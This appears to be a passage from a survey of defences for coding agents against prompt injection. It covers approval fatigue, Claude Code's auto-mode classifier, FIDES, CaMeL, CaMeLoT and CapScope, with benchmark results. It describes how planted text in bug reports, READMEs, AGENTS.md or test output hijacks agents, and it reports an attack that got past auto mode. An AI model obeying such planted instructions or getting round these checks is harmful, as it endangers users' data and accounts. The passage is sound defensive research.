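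Developers can also limit the damage a stolen credential can do. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. A credential that expires within minutes would leave a thief little time to use it, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it while it is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there. The Azure DevOps attack exploited this gap.

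### Why people approve dangerous actions

Many coding agents ask for approval before they do anything risky. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking but needs approval to use any other tool. An agent can easily make dozens of these requests in a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

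The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But developers also avoid approval requests in their own work. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active terminal users had set up rules that approve some commands in advance.

In auto mode, now Claude Code's default, a classifier blocks tool calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can then look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the study. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

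Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are better evidence that automatic review can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic reviewer.

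These attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, and none was adapted to auto mode. Later that month, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80 per cent of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code. Willison still prefers auto mode to constant approval requests, and the study of testers supports that preference, but the classifier is itself a model that an attacker can try to fool.

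### Labelling data by trust

Information-flow control gives the harness a firmer basis for refusing an action. It attaches a label to every piece of data and keeps track of how the data combine. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built it into an agent called FIDES at Microsoft. One part of each label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, then

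trust(*z*) = the lower of trust(*x*) and trust(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A single untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read *x*, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read *y*, only Bob and Carol may read *z*, which is computed from both.

The harness checks these labels before each tool call. One policy permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another lets the agent send data only to people allowed to read it. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to answer the newest bug report on a public project, and the agent also looks at a private settings file.

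| Step | Label of the source | Label of the context afterwards | Harness's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The maintainer makes the request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | None needed |
| 2. The agent reads the bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| 3. The agent reads the settings file | Trusted, team only | Untrusted, team only | Allow |
| 4. The agent proposes a public reply | The current context | Untrusted, team only | Refuse |

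The reply breaks both policies because a stranger's text influenced it and it may contain information restricted to the team. The harness can block it without determining whether the bug report is an attack, but it would also block a reply that only thanked the person for the report.

FIDES reduces such refusals by hiding untrusted data from the main model. At step 2, the harness would store the bug report in a variable and give the main model only the variable's name, so the context would remain trusted. The main model could then have a second model without tools read the report and answer a question about it. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the attacker's text can pass on just one bit of information, which a policy may treat as safe enough. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, such as that a harmless bug is urgent.

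Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies and none against FIDES with them. The zero is partly a result of the test setup, because they had labelled every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted. In a real deployment, someone has to decide which data to trust without knowing where attacks will appear.

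The next table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent (%) | Ordinary agent with labels and policies (%) | FIDES with policies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four groups fell from 84 per cent for the ordinary agent to 50 per cent for FIDES. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, handled the variables better and raised the travel result from 41 to 68 per cent. But many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The same rule would block a coding agent from following a README's setup steps.

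### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025, building on Willison's earlier proposal to have one model plan and another read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works with the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him about a meeting.

1. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts the address and sends Bob the details.
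2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts the program. It fetches the messages and records where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts an email address from the messages.
4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with a record that it came from the messages.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the proposed call and these records to a policy, which allows or denies it.

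A planted message can't add a step, because the program was complete before either model saw the messages. It can still make the reading model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Only the policy can stop the agent from using that address, for instance by requiring recipients' addresses to come from a trusted source. That policy would also block Bob's real address, unless the team counted its own messages as trusted.

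Kolluri and colleagues report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of AgentDojo tasks an agent completes by up to 30 per cent and process more tokens than model-based defences. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the protected agent is assumed to get no human help, while the unprotected one may act as though a person had approved everything.

Another cost is that CaMeL checks policies only during execution, so an agent may do most of a long task before the interpreter reaches a forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a check before the program starts. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests each one against rules such as

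AG( send_money ⇒ ¬( recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted ) )

AG means the rule must hold at every point on every path through the program. This rule requires that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment come from untrusted data. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the planning model, which can repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

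*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes that the request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. CaMeL doesn't fully protect against side channels, in which an attacker infers private information from an agent's observable behaviour. A series of data transfers can also add up to a leak even if each one is permitted.

Correct policies are hard to write. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines CaMeL's policy for payments in AgentDojo, which requires the recipient to come from the user. This policy would stop an agent from paying a bill if the account details were in the bill. It doesn't require the amount to come from the user, so if a user asked the agent to repay a friend for some flowers and it looked up the price online, a planted instruction could inflate the payment. The CaMeLoT rule above would prevent this,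 but would also stop the agent from using a genuine price from the web.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

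| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any untrusted data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text without tools |
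| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes unneeded text, such as the user's original prompt, before the model writes its answer |

The protection is often partial. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss, a fixed plan prevents text in the calendar from changing the recipient, but that text can still change the email's contents.

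Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of application and found only the dual LLM suitable for a software engineering agent. In their safest version, the reading model converts outside code and documentation into a strict list of available functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and the coding model sees only this list. An attack is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the coding model loses every explanation and example. It could perhaps call an outside library correctly but would struggle to find a bug in one.

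"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" also considers asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. A hijacked agent could get round this by adding a malicious package to the program's code and leaving the developer to install it later. The paper concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and recommends building agents for narrower purposes.

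### CapScope

A harness can also restrict the agent's permissions while leaving it free to change its plan. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that does this for the coding agent Pi. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, based on the user's request and the project's file names. Ordinary software checks the prediction and fixes it as the limit for the whole task. A coordinating agent then divides the work among sub-agents, each with its own smaller set of permissions.

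A permission is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is an effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the call's details, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. The harness allows a call only if the agent making it holds a permission for that effect and the details pass the test. An agent may delegate a permission (*e*, φ′) only if

φ′(*a*) ⇒ φ(*a*) for all *a*

so every call that the new permission allows must already fall within the old one. Permission to write anywhere in a folder can shrink to one file in it, but not the reverse.

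Suppose test output contains a false notice with an instruction to replace a security key in the source code. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the notice but can't edit source files. The sub-agent that repairs the bug has that permission. A single policy for the whole task would have to let both sub-agents edit source files, so it couldn't prevent the attack.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, with attacks in five places, including the README, source comments and test output. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 75 runs for each kind of restriction.

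| Restriction | Attacks carried out (of 75) | Repairs completed (of 75) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| One policy for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the attacks used ordinary project operations. With CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the permission check. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Planted text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions it passes on.

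The mean time more than doubled, partly because the model often repeated a call after a refusal. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests worked out the right edit, but the edit never reached the sub-agent that could make it. The remaining three had working code but ran out of time.

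The results come from one small model, Qwen3.5-flash, and from fixed attacks whose goals were unrelated to the repair. An attacker who knew the design could target something the sub-agent was allowed to do, such as adding a second flaw to the file it was repairing. CapScope also doesn't control what an approved command, such as a test run, does once it starts, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

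### When the plan has to change

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, object that a fixed plan can't handle much of ordinary coding. If a user asks an agent to run the tests and fix whatever fails, the agent can plan in advance to run the tests, read the errors and edit the code. But one error may point to a wrong boundary check and another to a timing problem that requires restructuring several files. Each edit can also produce a new error. The agent can't decide what to change until it has read the output, and an attacker may have written part of that output.

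AgentDojo hardly tests this situation. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policies partway through. Costa and colleagues counted any task where the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. This broader definition covered only 5 per cent of the office tasks, but 44 per cent of the banking tasks. CaMeL and FIDES therefore probably complete a higher share of AgentDojo tasks than they would of coding tasks.

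One reply is to plan for several possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the planning model writes a complete program with loops and branches before the agent sees anything. Which branch runs depends on what a separate model finds in each screenshot. Xiang and colleagues respond that nobody can list every error in advance, and that an attacker who controls what the agent sees may be able to choose the branch. The attacker would still be limited to actions the planner had included.

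Other work on CaMeL leaves the objection largely unanswered. CaMeLoT can revise a plan that breaks a policy, but only before the agent has read anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems, but still requires that what the agents read not influence the plan.

FIDES is more flexible, because its main model may open a variable and read the untrusted text directly. The context then becomes untrusted, so a person has to approve each later action that the policy would otherwise block. Kolluri and colleagues built a version called PRUDENTIA, designed to reduce these interruptions. It tells the model about the policies so that the model can take them into account when planning. The model can also ask the user to confirm that a piece of data is trustworthy before opening it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

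They measured the share of *n* tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions each:

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with at most *k* interventions) / *n*

With no interventions, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it reduced the total number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no interventions on WASP, the browser benchmark, but WASP's tasks never require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads, so that result is weak evidence of how well PRUDENTIA would handle debugging.

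Users might also answer more carefully if they saw fewer requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although they may often reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve every request and ran these tests without attacks. They therefore didn't measure how often someone would vouch for a document containing a planted instruction, which a human reader might be unable to see.

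Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge changes to the plan, but give it only a structured summary of each proposed change instead of the untrusted text. The summary might include a new library to install and the source of the suggestion. The agent could also predict, before opening a page, whether it should contain instructions, as a library's installation guide should and a page of sales figures should not. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model in this role rules out a complete guarantee, and they present no experiments.

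CapScope avoids part of the problem because an agent can revise its plan freely within its permissions. But the agent may discover that it needs a new permission. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a crash and finds that the evidence is in a log outside the project, which no one could have known at the start. CapScope can ask the user to approve a single extra permission in such a case, but its designers switched this feature off for their tests. They expect missing permissions and approval requests to be more common in large or long-running tasks, where people would again have to answer many requests.
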